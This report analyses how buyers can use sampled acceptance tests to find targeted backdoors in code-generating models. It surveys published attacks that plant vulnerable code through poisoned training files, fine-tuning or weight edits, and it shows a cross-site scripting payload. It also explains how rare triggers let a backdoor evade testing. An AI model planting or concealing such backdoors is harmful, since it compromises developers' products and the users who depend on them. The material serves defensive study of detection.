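# What sampling-based acceptance tests can and cannot show about hidden backdoors in code-generating models

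## What is a targeted code suggestion backdoor, and how does an acceptance test look for one?

A code model is a language model that writes source code. Some suggest the next few lines in an editor as a developer types. Others work as agents that read files, run commands and edit whole projects with little supervision. Many organisations use code models they did not train. They either rent access from a vendor, sending text and getting text back, or download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a public hub and run the model themselves.

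A targeted code suggestion backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a code-generating model. In nearly all situations, the model writes the same code it would have written without the backdoor. In a small set of situations that the attacker chose in advance, it writes code with a security hole. A developer who accepts that code puts the hole into a product, where the attacker can exploit it later. A buyer's natural precaution is to run an acceptance test before adopting the model. The buyer has the model write a lot of code, checks it for security holes, and adopts the model if none turn up.

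### From context to completion

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating until the line or function is complete. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) give this description of the autocompleters they attacked in *You Autocomplete Me*.

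The context is everything the model receives before it starts to write. For the autocompleters of 2020, that was the file above the cursor. A coding agent receives much more. In one task from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), an agent is asked to build a web service in Flask, a Python framework for websites. Its context includes a short prompt, a README file explaining that users will write and render their own page templates, a formal specification of the service's interface, and, if the experimenters add one, a security hint. The files the agent opens and the output of the commands it runs also become part of the context. A change in any of these can change the code the agent writes.

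Two runs on the same context can also give different code, because the software picks tokens by probability. The temperature setting controls how much they differ. At zero, the software takes the likeliest token each time, and the output hardly varies. At 1.0, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so each completion is one random draw and a rare output may take a great many draws to appear. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the experimenters planted a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, then drew 512 texts from the model at temperature 1.0 with no prompt. Only one of the texts related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

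### A web handler with a hole in it

Suppose a developer is writing the part of a website that shows a visitor's profile page. The code so far reads the visitor's name from the web address:

```python
@app.route("/profile")
def profile():
    name = request.args.get("name")
```

The model has to finish the function. Here are two ways to do it:

```python
    # completion A
    return render_template("profile.html", name=name)

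    # completion B
    with open("templates/profile.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
```

For a visitor named Alice, both produce the same page. But an attacker can send the victim a link with JavaScript where the name should be, and if the site copies that text into the page unchanged, the victim's browser runs it. This is cross-site scripting, which Flask's *Security Considerations* define as injecting arbitrary HTML, and with it JavaScript, into a website. The mistake is common, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it first, as CWE-79, as did the previous year's list.

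Completion A is safe because the software escapes text before putting it into the page, which means replacing characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays but does not execute. According to Flask's *Templates* page, Flask does this automatically for templates ending in `.html` when the code calls `render_template()`. Completion B bypasses Flask's setting by directly calling Jinja, the template engine that Flask uses. Both completions come from *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which notes that both are valid Python and fit the surrounding code, so a casual reader would not notice the difference.

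Whether a completion is vulnerable depends on where it is used. The line in completion B is harmless in a script that fills in a plain-text email from fixed values. Here it is a vulnerability because the text comes from an untrusted user and ends up in a web page. Below, "payload" means completion B in a handler like this one, the vulnerable code that the backdoored model writes when its trigger is present.

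### How the behaviour gets into the model

Code models learn from public repositories, which anyone can publish, so even an attacker with no access to the model can try to poison its training data. Schuster and colleagues noted that developers of autocompleters typically chose training files by popularity, that about 600 GitHub stars were enough to put a Python repository in the top 5,000, and that several online services sold stars. The amount of poisoned data can be small. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models (trained them further on new files) on 80,000 clean files and added just 20 poisoned examples for most of the attacks they studied.

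An attacker with more access can fine-tune the model on the bad files directly instead of planting them in public repositories. This can happen wherever someone else handles the model, such as at the company that hosts an editor plugin or on a rented training server. Schuster and colleagues observed that this tampering is harder to trace than a change to source code, since version control systems typically do not track the history of weight files. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as two ways for an attacker to run commands through somebody else's coding agent.

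An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted a working one by rewriting the weights of fewer than ten neurons. Users often run a copy of a model that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or merged since its original release, and such an edit could be made at any of those steps. An attacker could also make it through a compromised account or storage system, which exposes models a company has built for itself, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

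All of these differ from ordinary malware in a model's files, which is a program that runs when somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such programs, but a backdoor in the weights contains none. When Microsoft introduced a scanner for these backdoors, it described a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, telling it to do a particular thing if a particular phrase appears.

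The condition makes the problem hard. In an untargeted attack, which has no condition, the poisoned model writes completion B in any profile page for any customer, and a buyer who asks for a few dozen web handlers has a fair chance of noticing. A targeted attack adds a trigger, a feature of the context that switches the behaviour on. Suppose the buyer's payments team has an in-house Python module, `ledgerkit`, which most of the team's files import. The attacker wants completion B in files that import `ledgerkit` and completion A everywhere else.

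In the attack that Schuster and colleagues describe, the attacker prepares one set of files that contain a feature identifying the target along with the insecure choice, and another set that lack the feature and make the secure choice. A model trained on both learns to make the insecure choice when the feature is present. The feature can be as ordinary as an import line, a copyright notice, or a programmer's name in a comment. The victim's code already contains this trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the victim's files. To choose the feature, Schuster and colleagues collected names and snippets from the target's files, compared them with a random set of other people's files, and discarded any that appeared in both. This makes the trigger rare in other people's code, so a buyer who tests the model on general public code will rarely prompt it with the trigger.

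Papers use "backdoor" and "trigger" inconsistently. Yan and colleagues use "backdoor" only for attacks with a trigger and call untargeted attacks "poisoning". Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" for any place in the code where the developer faces the security choice, and would call the import line a "targeting feature". In this report, the trigger is the whole condition, which in the example is a file that imports `ledgerkit` and has a handler that is about to put user input on a page. A `ledgerkit` file that only calculates interest does not meet this condition, because it has no place for the payload.

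The trigger for an agent's backdoor can appear after the agent starts working. Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers in the user's request, such as a repository name, from triggers the agent encounters during the work, such as the name of a production server in a command's output.

### What the buyer knows and can reach

A buyer may have one of two levels of access to the model. With text access, the buyer can only send contexts and read completions. Yan and colleagues built their scanner for a defender with this level of access, who can query the model but cannot see its parameters, internal states or training data. A buyer who holds the weights can also run the model privately, measure what happens inside it and compare its numbers with those of another copy. Some tools require the weights. Microsoft's scanner, for example, does not work on models that customers reach only through a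 vendor's interface.

Neither grade gives the buyer the trigger or the payload, or shows whether a backdoor exists. Most models presumably have none, so finding nothing is also the expected result for an honest vendor's model. Gao and colleagues study an easier case, in which a service provider has a bad completion reported by a user and all the fine-tuning files, and works backwards from the completion to the files. A buyer deciding whether to adopt a model has neither the completion nor the files.

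Yan and colleagues narrow one of these unknowns by letting their defender list vulnerability classes in advance. They argue that auditors usually work this way and that attackers commonly pick well-known weaknesses because those activate reliably. Cross-site scripting would be on most such lists. But a buyer who follows this approach assumes that the payload belongs to a listed class. Microsoft's stated standard for its own scanner is stricter and allows no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour.

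In the attacks that Schuster and colleagues describe, the attacker cannot access the model or its inputs once the model is in use, so must decide everything beforehand.

### The test, step by step

The buyer first chooses contexts, which might come from a public benchmark, prompts that the security team writes, or the company's own repositories. A common method for completion models is to cut off an existing file just before the line of interest, as in the profile example. Yan and colleagues suggest collecting contexts from public code in the same way.

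Next the buyer generates one or more completions per context. The settings should match those the developers will use. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token at each step, so the test could miss a payload that the model would write one time in five when sampled, even with the trigger present.

The buyer then has to inspect the output. Static scanners search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Semgrep, which makes one, publishes rules for cross-site scripting in Flask and advises developers to generally use `render_template()` when showing data to users, so its rules are meant for code like completion B. Its documentation says the rules identify potential problems and do not establish that anyone could exploit them. Buyers can add a second language model as a judge, or a human reviewer. All of these checks miss some vulnerabilities. Yan and colleagues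 cite earlier work in which attackers rewrote payloads so that static scanners, language-model judges and human readers did not flag them. Vulnerabilities can also lie outside the inspected code. Flask's security page warns that automatic escaping does not protect a value placed in an unquoted HTML attribute, and that mistake would be in the template file, which a scan of the handler alone does not cover.

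In the last step of the simplest version, the buyer accepts the model if the test finds no planted vulnerability. Ordinary models also write insecure code by mistake, and a flagged completion is not labeled as planted or accidental. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat a passed audit as evidence rather than a guarantee, since a model can pass and still misbehave on a trigger that nobody tried.

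### The quantities that decide the outcome

Seven quantities describe the test and what comes after it.

| Symbol | Name | In the profile-page example |
|---|---|---|
| q | trigger prevalence | The share of contexts in which a file that imports `ledgerkit` is about to put user input on a page |
| a | activation rate | The probability that one completion in such a context contains the payload, completion B |
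| s | detector sensitivity | The probability that the scanner, judge or reviewer flags the payload when it is there |
| b | baseline rate | The share of completions that are vulnerable when no trigger is present, through ordinary error |
| p | per-sample detection probability | q × a × s, the chance that one test completion exposes the backdoor |
| n | test size | The number of completions the buyer examines before adoption |
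| N | deployment volume | The number of completions the developers receive from the model afterwards |

The attacker largely controls a, which attack papers report as the attack success rate. Gao and colleagues define that rate as the proportion of target prompts for which the model generates the code the attacker wanted. The buyer controls n and has some influence over s.

Trigger prevalence, q, is hard to pin down because it is a property of a set of contexts, not of the model. The same backdoor might have a q of one in twenty within the payments team, one in a thousand across the company, and zero on a public benchmark that never mentions `ledgerkit`. If q is one in a thousand, the payload appears in nine of ten triggered completions, and the scanner catches eight of ten payloads, then p is 0.00072, or about seven in ten thousand completions.

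Deployment volume matters because developers receive far more suggestions than any test examines. Five hundred developers who each receive 40 suggestions a day get 20,000 in total. A test of 5,000 completions, which would be a serious effort if people had to review the findings, covers only as many suggestions as those developers receive in a few hours of normal work.

The simplest calculations with these quantities rest on two assumptions. One is that the samples are independent, so that the result of one completion doesn't help predict the next. Ten completions of a single profile page violate this assumption because they all share the same file, which either imports `ledgerkit` or doesn't. The buyer has then tested the activation rate up to ten times but sampled the trigger prevalence only once.

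The other assumption is that the test contexts come from the same distribution as the contexts in which the model will be used. Testing on a benchmark of public code breaks this assumption, and so does the passage of time between testing and use. Zeng and colleagues open with an agent that turns malicious when the date 2027-01-01 appears in the terminal. A buyer who tests in 2026 with the real date will not produce that context, however many completions they generate. Both assumptions simplify the first calculations, and later sections drop them.

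## How often does a planted trigger fire, and how normal is the model otherwise?

Researchers who plant backdoors in code models mostly measure them the same way. They have the model complete contexts with and without the trigger, then count the payloads in each set. The activation rate is the share of triggered completions that contain the payload. Payloads can also appear without the trigger, either because the backdoor leaks or because the model would have written the same code without being poisoned. Running the unpoisoned model on the same contexts separates these two causes.

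### How often the payload appears

Schuster and colleagues believed that their 2020 attack was the first to change a model's behaviour only for chosen users. They picked ten repositories of at least 30 files each and attacked two autocompleters, one of which used GPT-2. One payload was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical ciphertext. They measured the attack by inserting a line that selects an encryption mode into the target repositories' files and recording the model's top suggestion.

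The unpoisoned GPT-2 model never ranked ECB, an insecure encryption mode, as its top suggestion. After fine-tuning on poisoned files, the model ranked ECB first in 73.6% of the targeted files. It also gave ECB an average probability of 73.1%, so a developer would see it about as often at temperature 1.0 as at temperature zero. Payloads that selected an obsolete connection protocol or weakened password-based encryption came first in 69.6% and 71.5% of files, respectively. When the attacker could only add files to the training corpus, ECB came first in 49.5% of targeted files.

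Later attackers also had to get their files past the scanners that clean training data. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani et al., 2024) does this, but it restricts the choice of trigger. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) explain in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that the victim's code must contain a word fragment that also appears in the payload, so the attacker may have to settle for a rarer trigger or a different payload.

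Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, re-ran TrojanPuzzle alongside their own attack, CodeBreaker. They fine-tuned CodeGen-Multi, a small model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. Each test used 40 files, with ten completions per file, giving 400 completions with the trigger and 400 without. They repeated this after each of three training passes and kept the highest rate among three temperatures. The percentages below are averages over the three passes.

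In TrojanPuzzle, how often the trigger worked depended heavily on the payload. With a fixed comment as the trigger, the payload appeared in 39.6% of completions when it was a web request that skips certificate checks, 8% when it was the unsafe template rendering in completion B, and 1.9% when it was a server that accepts connections on every network interface.

CodeBreaker tested three kinds of trigger: a fixed comment, an import of an obscure module called `freq`, and an import that most programs of the relevant kind contain anyway. It also tested three versions of each payload, disguised to different degrees against scanners. When the payload was the unchecked web request, the comment produced it in 27% to 35% of completions, depending on the version, and the obscure import in 16% to 32%. The common import, `import requests`, produced it in only 5% to 9%. Two older attacks, re-run on this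 payload, had success rates ranging from 39% with the comment to 21% with the obscure import, and 10% or less with the common import.

Yan, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the ordinary training files. They estimate that more than 700 of the 80,000 files used `import requests` normally, far outnumbering the 160 poisoned ones. Their results for completion B fit this explanation. The common import there, `from flask import render_template`, produced the payload in 33% to 36% of completions, about as often as the comment did. Files that use `render_template` are much rarer in their corpus, and by the same calculation only about 100 of them would have been in the training set.

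An average activation rate can also hide large differences between contexts. In one CodeBreaker run with the comment trigger, the model completed each of 40 files containing the trigger ten times, and 178 of the 400 completions (44.5%) contained the payload. If every file had shared that rate, almost all of them would have produced the payload at least once, but at least 15 never did.

Two 2026 demonstrations used larger models and triggers that no one has to type. In *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the layout of the code. The poisoned models write vulnerable code when the surrounding file follows the conventions of Yapf, an automatic Python formatter. The main target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which the researchers tested on real public scripts in five classes of weakness. Of 618 scripts that handle outside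 input, 90.9% received a completion with improper input validation. The rate was 95.2% for cross-site scripting (251 scripts), 80.9% for command injection (220), 64.8% for path traversal (441), and 35.3% for SQL injection (170). The researchers suspect that Qwen's safety training lowered the SQL injection rate.

The model ran at temperature zero, so each script gave one completion. A completion counted as vulnerable only if CodeQL, a static analyser, flagged it. These percentages therefore depend on CodeQL's sensitivity, and the true activation rate is higher wherever it missed a payload.

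Ordinary precautions did little to lower the triggered rates. When Tran and colleagues told the model to write secure code, the rates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. They also fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts, as a cautious buyer might. Its triggered rate fell only from 85.8% to 84.6% for cross-site scripting, but from 72.4% to 60.2% for SQL injection.

Mada reports the highest rates in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security products, and fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. Mada trained them to repair security bugs and, when the file belonged to the Linux kernel, to also add a line that prints the word "Hacked". All five models added the line on all 613 kernel prompts, and they still made the correct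 repair every time.

The 100% result is less surprising because the payload is the same harmless line in every file, which is presumably easier to learn than a vulnerability that has to fit the surrounding code. It is also less surprising because the 463 prompts, out of 613, that used kernel files Mada had kept out of training came from only four files. The test shows that a model can recognise a codebase from its paths and style, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably a real vulnerability would appear across the whole kernel.

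High rates in newer commercial models come from a different kind of attack. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) got five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to write malicious code in 55% to 90% of attempts on 175 programming problems. The attacker intercepts the developer's prompt and adds instructions and examples to it. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so testing the model before adoption would not reveal a backdoor.

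### What happens when the trigger is absent

The attacker wants the payload to appear only in the targeted context, and Schuster and colleagues found that fine-tuning can achieve this almost completely. Outside the targeted repositories, ECB was the top suggestion in 0.3% of files. The rate of bad suggestions for the obsolete protocol fell there from 3.0% before the attack to 0.8% after it, because the attack had also trained the model to make the secure choice in non-targeted code. A buyer who tested the model only on such code would have found it slightly safer than the original.

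Poisoning the training corpus affected non-targeted files much more than fine-tuning did. ECB ranked first in 22.0% of those files, up from zero. Every file contained a line that selects an encryption mode, so this rate applies only to code that makes that choice. If a buyer asked this model to choose an encryption mode in ten unrelated projects, the chance of seeing ECB ranked first at least once would be about 92%, compared with about 3% for the fine-tuned model.

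These files are near-miss contexts, which resemble the triggered ones but lack the condition that sets off the payload. They test a backdoor's precision more strictly than unrelated code, where the payload could not be inserted anyway.

Yan, Wang and colleagues also tested near misses, using files that reached the same security choice without the trigger. When the trigger was a comment, CodeBreaker's version of completion B appeared in at most 2 of 400 untriggered completions. When the trigger was the obscure import, the count was 55 to 80 of 400 after one training pass and 9 to 15 after three. For the Flask import, it was about 30 after one pass and 10 to 12 after three. Their tables give no rate for an unpoisoned model, but only 10 of 432,243 ordinary files in one part of their corpus used the unsafe call, so almost all of these completions are probably leakage. The researchers suggest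 that the model distinguishes a comment from normal programming more easily than it does an import.

Leakage depended on the payload as well as the trigger. For the unchecked web request, most CodeBreaker runs leaked in 6 or fewer of 400 completions, but one leaked in 20 of them.

Tran and colleagues present their models as stealthy on untriggered code. For input validation, the increase in vulnerable completions is small, from 3.4% for the original Qwen model to 5.8% for the poisoned one. For cross-site scripting, however, the rate rose from 1.2% to 9.5%, or from about 3 of the 251 test scripts to about 24. On 800 test scripts generated by a language model, the same poisoned model did slightly better than the original, with 17.7% of completions vulnerable against 20.9%. Whether this model looks worse than the original therefore depends on the test files, and a buyer who used only the generated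 scripts would see no increase in vulnerable code.

The untriggered scripts were unformatted, so the comparison does not show what the model does with code in a similar style, such as that of Black, another popular Python formatter. The closest test of similar styles changed up to five of Yapf's own settings on a smaller poisoned model. The backdoor still fired, though less often. For input validation, the rate fell from about 97% to about 91%. After extra training on altered styles, the rate stayed above 98%. The backdoor can therefore fire on layouts other than Yapf's default, so a team that has customised its formatter is still at risk.

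The backdoor was somewhat less precise when its trigger was a more common code style. When Tran and colleagues used Black or one of three other widespread styles instead of Yapf, about 43% of the scripts generated without the trigger had cross-site scripting flaws, more than double the original model's 20.9%. They attribute Yapf's better result to its distinctive look.

Mada's near-miss prompts were the strictest, because they came from software that looks most like the target. The 162 prompts included code from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, two other operating systems, and from C programs such as the web server nginx. None produced the payload in any of the five models, and neither did 166 prompts in other languages or from real repair jobs. This is strong evidence against frequent leakage, but the tests could have missed a rare leak. If the payload appeared in one untriggered completion in 200,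 a set of 328 completions would contain none about a fifth of the time.

Some poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones in general programming ability, while others were noticeably weaker. Yan, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary code better. It was 2.82 to 2.88 for their poisoned models and 2.80 to 2.90 for a model they fine-tuned on clean files. Schuster and colleagues found that the correct completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before the attack and about 92% after most of the fine-tuning attacks.

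Tran and colleagues report larger drops in performance in their results than in their abstract, which gives an example of a drop of less than 5% on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original model solved 85.4% of HumanEval, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP the score fell from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. A buyer who knew the original's scores would notice losses of this size. To anyone else, the poisoned model would look like a decent model a little behind its competitors.

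Even triggered output can look normal to programmers. Yan, Wang and colleagues had ten programmers complete a web task with the poisoned model, without telling them the study was about insecure suggestions. Nine accepted at least one of the two payloads.

### How many poisoned files it takes

Mada cites joint research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in a language model. That number stayed roughly constant however large the model was. The poisoned documents' share of the training data mattered little, so a huge training set did not dilute their effect. Mada also cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples, the same number Gao and colleagues used, were enough to plant a backdoor in a code model with a training set of 450,000.

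In CodeBreaker, ordinary files diluted the poisoned ones when the trigger was `import requests`, which seems to contradict the 250-document result. The two results are compatible if dilution comes only from clean files that contain the trigger. Several hundred normal uses of a popular library would then weaken the backdoor, while millions of files that never mention an in-house module such as `ledgerkit` would leave it intact. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Mada does not say which triggers the 250-document result covers. If it is right, a trigger that is rare in public code takes few poisoned files to plant and is also hard to find.

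A buyer therefore learns little about whether a model has a backdoor from knowing that the vendor's training set is large or mostly reputable.

### What decides trigger prevalence

In the attack papers, the trigger appears by design in every context of one test set and in no context of the other, so the results don't show how often a particular team would encounter it. Rubel and colleagues note that the choice of trigger directly determines who the victims are.

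Schuster and colleagues come closest to publishing a value of q. One of their targets was a small repository whose files began with an unusual pattern of blank and comment lines. That pattern occurred in 0.1% of the other repositories and files they sampled, and only 2% of repositories contained code that selects an AES encryption mode. They multiplied these rates to estimate that about 2 files per 100,000 repositories elsewhere would meet both conditions. The identifying text is much more common inside a target. Two module names covered 77% of the files in one project, and a single author line covered 92% in another.

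The files that Yan, Wang and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how often triggers built on common libraries might fire. Of 432,243 public Python files, 4,124 (about one in 105) called `requests.get()`, 536 (about one in 800) called `render_template`, and 404 (about one in 1,070) bound a network socket. The files came from repositories with at least 100 stars, so the shares in a given company's code could be very different.

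A formatting trigger can be present throughout an organisation's code. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub require contributors to follow a code style, usually with automatic tools. If a team runs Yapf on every file, any file with a place for the payload meets the condition, but very few would if the team ran Black. Exposure to Mada's backdoor varies just as sharply, since kernel developers meet the trigger in nearly all their work and a payments company may never meet it. A buyer therefore has to estimate q from its own code.

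The table gives the measured rates. CodeBreaker's figures are ranges over the three payload versions, averaged over three training passes. The last column gives the same model's rate before the attack, on untriggered contexts.

| Study and model | Trigger | Payload | Activation rate (a) | Rate without trigger | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, GPT-2, fine-tuned | Text typical of one repository | ECB encryption | 73.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
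| Same, poisoned training corpus | Text typical of one repository | ECB encryption | 49.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Yan, Wang and colleagues, CodeGen-Multi 350M | Fixed comment | Cross-site scripting | 26–39% | Under 0.2% | Not given |
| Same | Obscure import | Cross-site scripting | 36–46% | 7.5–10% | Not given |
| Same | Common import (Flask) | Cross-site scripting | 33–36% | 4–5% | Not given |
| Same | Common import (`requests`) | No certificate check | 5–9% | 0.1–2% | Not given |
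| Tran and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Yapf formatting | Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Same | Yapf formatting | Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Same | Yapf formatting | SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Mada, five open-weight models | File from the Linux kernel | Harmless marker line | 100% | 0% | 0% |

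## How many samples does it take to see one triggered failure?

One test completion exposes the backdoor with probability p, the product of trigger prevalence q, activation rate a and detector sensitivity s, and shows nothing with probability 1 − p. If the n completions in a test are independent, they all show nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

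If each sample independently has probability p of showing the triggered failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A buyer who wants a 95% chance of detection therefore needs n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) samples. For small p, this is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p samples.

In the earlier example, p was 0.00072, or about one in 1,389. At that rate, a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor requires about 4,160 completions, and 5,000 completions give a 97% chance. A test of 1,389 completions would miss the backdoor 37% of the time.

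### What the samples cost

The example assumed an unusually reliable backdoor, with a = 0.9. The table below uses a = 0.4, close to what CodeBreaker achieved with its best triggers, and s = 0.8, which is high for payloads written to evade scanners.

The cost estimates assume that each context is 2,000 tokens and each completion 500. The suspect model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the price of both Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*) and OpenAI's latest model (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges every completion by reading the context and the code and writing a 200-token verdict. In September it cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Popular AI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*). Generating and judging each completion therefore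 takes 5,200 tokens and costs 5 cents. The estimates also assume that the judge flags 2% of completions, nearly all of them ordinary mistakes, and that a person spends ten minutes on each flagged completion.

| Trigger prevalence (q) | Completions for 95% detection | Tokens | Model cost | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 935 | 4.9 million | $47 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,360 | 49 million | $470 | 31 hours |
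| 1 in 10,000 | 93,600 | 490 million | $4,700 | 310 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 936,000 | 4.9 billion | $47,000 | 3,100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.4 million | 49 billion | $470,000 | 31,000 hours |

In every row, review at $100 an hour adds about 33 cents per completion, compared with 5 cents for the models. Most companies could afford the first two rows. The third takes one reviewer about two months, and the last takes about 17 working years. A stricter judge would flag fewer completions and save review time, but it would probably also miss more payloads, which lowers s and raises n.

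Agents change the bill further. If one agent session costs $2 to run, the 1-in-10,000 row costs about $187,000 before anyone reviews anything.

How reliably a backdoor activates matters less than how rare its trigger is. If the trigger appears in one context in 10,000 (q = 0.0001), the Yapf backdoor, with its 95.2% activation rate, would take about 39,000 completions to catch. CodeBreaker's weakest trigger, at 5%, would take about 750,000, or 19 times as many. Even if the payload appeared every time and the scanner never missed it, the buyer would still need 3/q completions, or 30,000.

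Attackers can lower q a long way without losing much activation. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) made one trigger stricter by adding a particular developer's author line. It had the model complete each of 40 triggered prompts 50 times and counted the prompts that produced the payload at least once. After three training passes, the simplest attack succeeded on 75% of prompts with the stricter trigger and 80% with the original. The TrojanPuzzle attack fell further, from 77.5% to 45%. A proportional drop in activation would less than double the required sample size, while restricting the trigger to one developer's files could multiply it by thousands.

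Schuster and colleagues estimate about 2 triggering files per 100,000 other repositories. If a buyer could somehow pick the most relevant file from each public repository, q would be 2 in 100,000. Even then, with Schuster's activation rate of 73.6% and a scanner that catches 80% of payloads, the buyer would need about 254,000 contexts.

### More contexts or more completions per context?

The formula so far assumes that each completion comes from its own prompt. Many test scripts instead draw several completions from each prompt, and the formula then has to account separately for sampling prompts and sampling completions.

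Suppose the buyer collects m contexts and generates k completions for each. In a context with the trigger, one completion exposes the backdoor with probability as, so at least one of the k does with probability 1 − (1 − as)^k. The context has the trigger with probability q. Multiplying these gives the chance that one context exposes the backdoor, and the chance that at least one of the m contexts does is

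**1 − [1 − q(1 − (1 − as)^k)]^m**

With q at 1 in 100 and the same a and s as before, here is what a budget of 1,000 completions buys:

| Contexts (m) | Completions per context (k) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 96% |
| 200 | 5 | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 50 | 18% |

If each context has a 1% chance of containing the trigger, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 contexts contains it, and sampling more completions from those contexts cannot change that. With m contexts, each containing the trigger with probability q, the chance of detection never exceeds 1 − (1 − q)^m, however many completions k are sampled per context.

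For a fixed number of completions, drawing one per context (k = 1) is always best if new contexts take no effort to obtain. Pick a context at random and let X be the chance that one completion there fails to expose the backdoor. X is 1 if the trigger is absent and 1 − as if it is present. If k completions all come from this context, they all fail with probability X^k, which averages E[X^k] over contexts. If they come from k separate contexts, they all fail with probability (E[X])^k. For k > 1, the function x^k is convex (its graph bends upward), so Jensen's inequality gives E[X^k] ≥ (E[X])^k. Repeats therefore miss the backdoor at least as often as fresh contexts do, and raising both sides to the power m extends this to the whole test. The two sides are equal only if X is the same in every context.

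The proof does not require X to have just two values, so it also covers a backdoor that works better in some files than others. For such a backdoor, the formula with a single a overstates what repeats achieve. In one CodeBreaker run, for example, many triggered files showed no payload in ten completions.

The same rule applies to measuring average scores. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one response per prompt gives the most precise estimate when the total number of responses is fixed but the number of prompts is not. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), k completions of one prompt are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between completions of the same prompt.

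For code, that correlation can be high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. At the median of 0.74, five runs on one problem give about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. These figures come from ordinary programming failures at a temperature of 0.3, so they may not apply to a planted payload.

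Sampling the same context more than once becomes worthwhile when new contexts cost money. Public code is nearly free, but an engineer may need to write a realistic context for an unreleased internal library. Let C be the cost of a new context divided by the cost of one completion. When q is small, the best k maximises (1 − (1 − as)^k) ÷ (C + k), the chance of exposing the backdoor in a triggered context per unit of money. Comparing k = 2 with k = 1 shows that a second completion is worthwhile once C exceeds as/(1 − as), or about 0.47 here.

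Suppose an engineer spends six minutes on each context, which costs $10 at $100 an hour, and each completion costs 38 cents, including the judge and the reviewer. C is then about 26, and the best k is 7. At q = 1 in 100, the buyer reaches a 95% detection probability with 320 contexts and 2,240 completions, for about $4,060. With one completion per context, the same detection probability requires 935 contexts and costs about $9,700.

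Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for estimating a model's score. On their data, repeats are worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a completion. Their threshold is higher because their models' results on a given problem rarely changed between runs. A buyer looking for a backdoor doesn't know a, so can't work out the best k exactly. If the payload appears every time the trigger does, and the scanner reliably catches it, every repeat is wasted. A handful of completions per expensive context is a reasonable compromise.

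Repeating a prompt also lowers input costs, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the discount is about 1.5 cents per repeat in this example, which is too little to justify repeats when contexts are free and people review the flags.

### Temperature zero, fixed seeds and near-duplicates

All these calculations assume that each completion is a fresh random draw. A common way to break the assumption is to run the test at temperature zero so that others can reproduce it.

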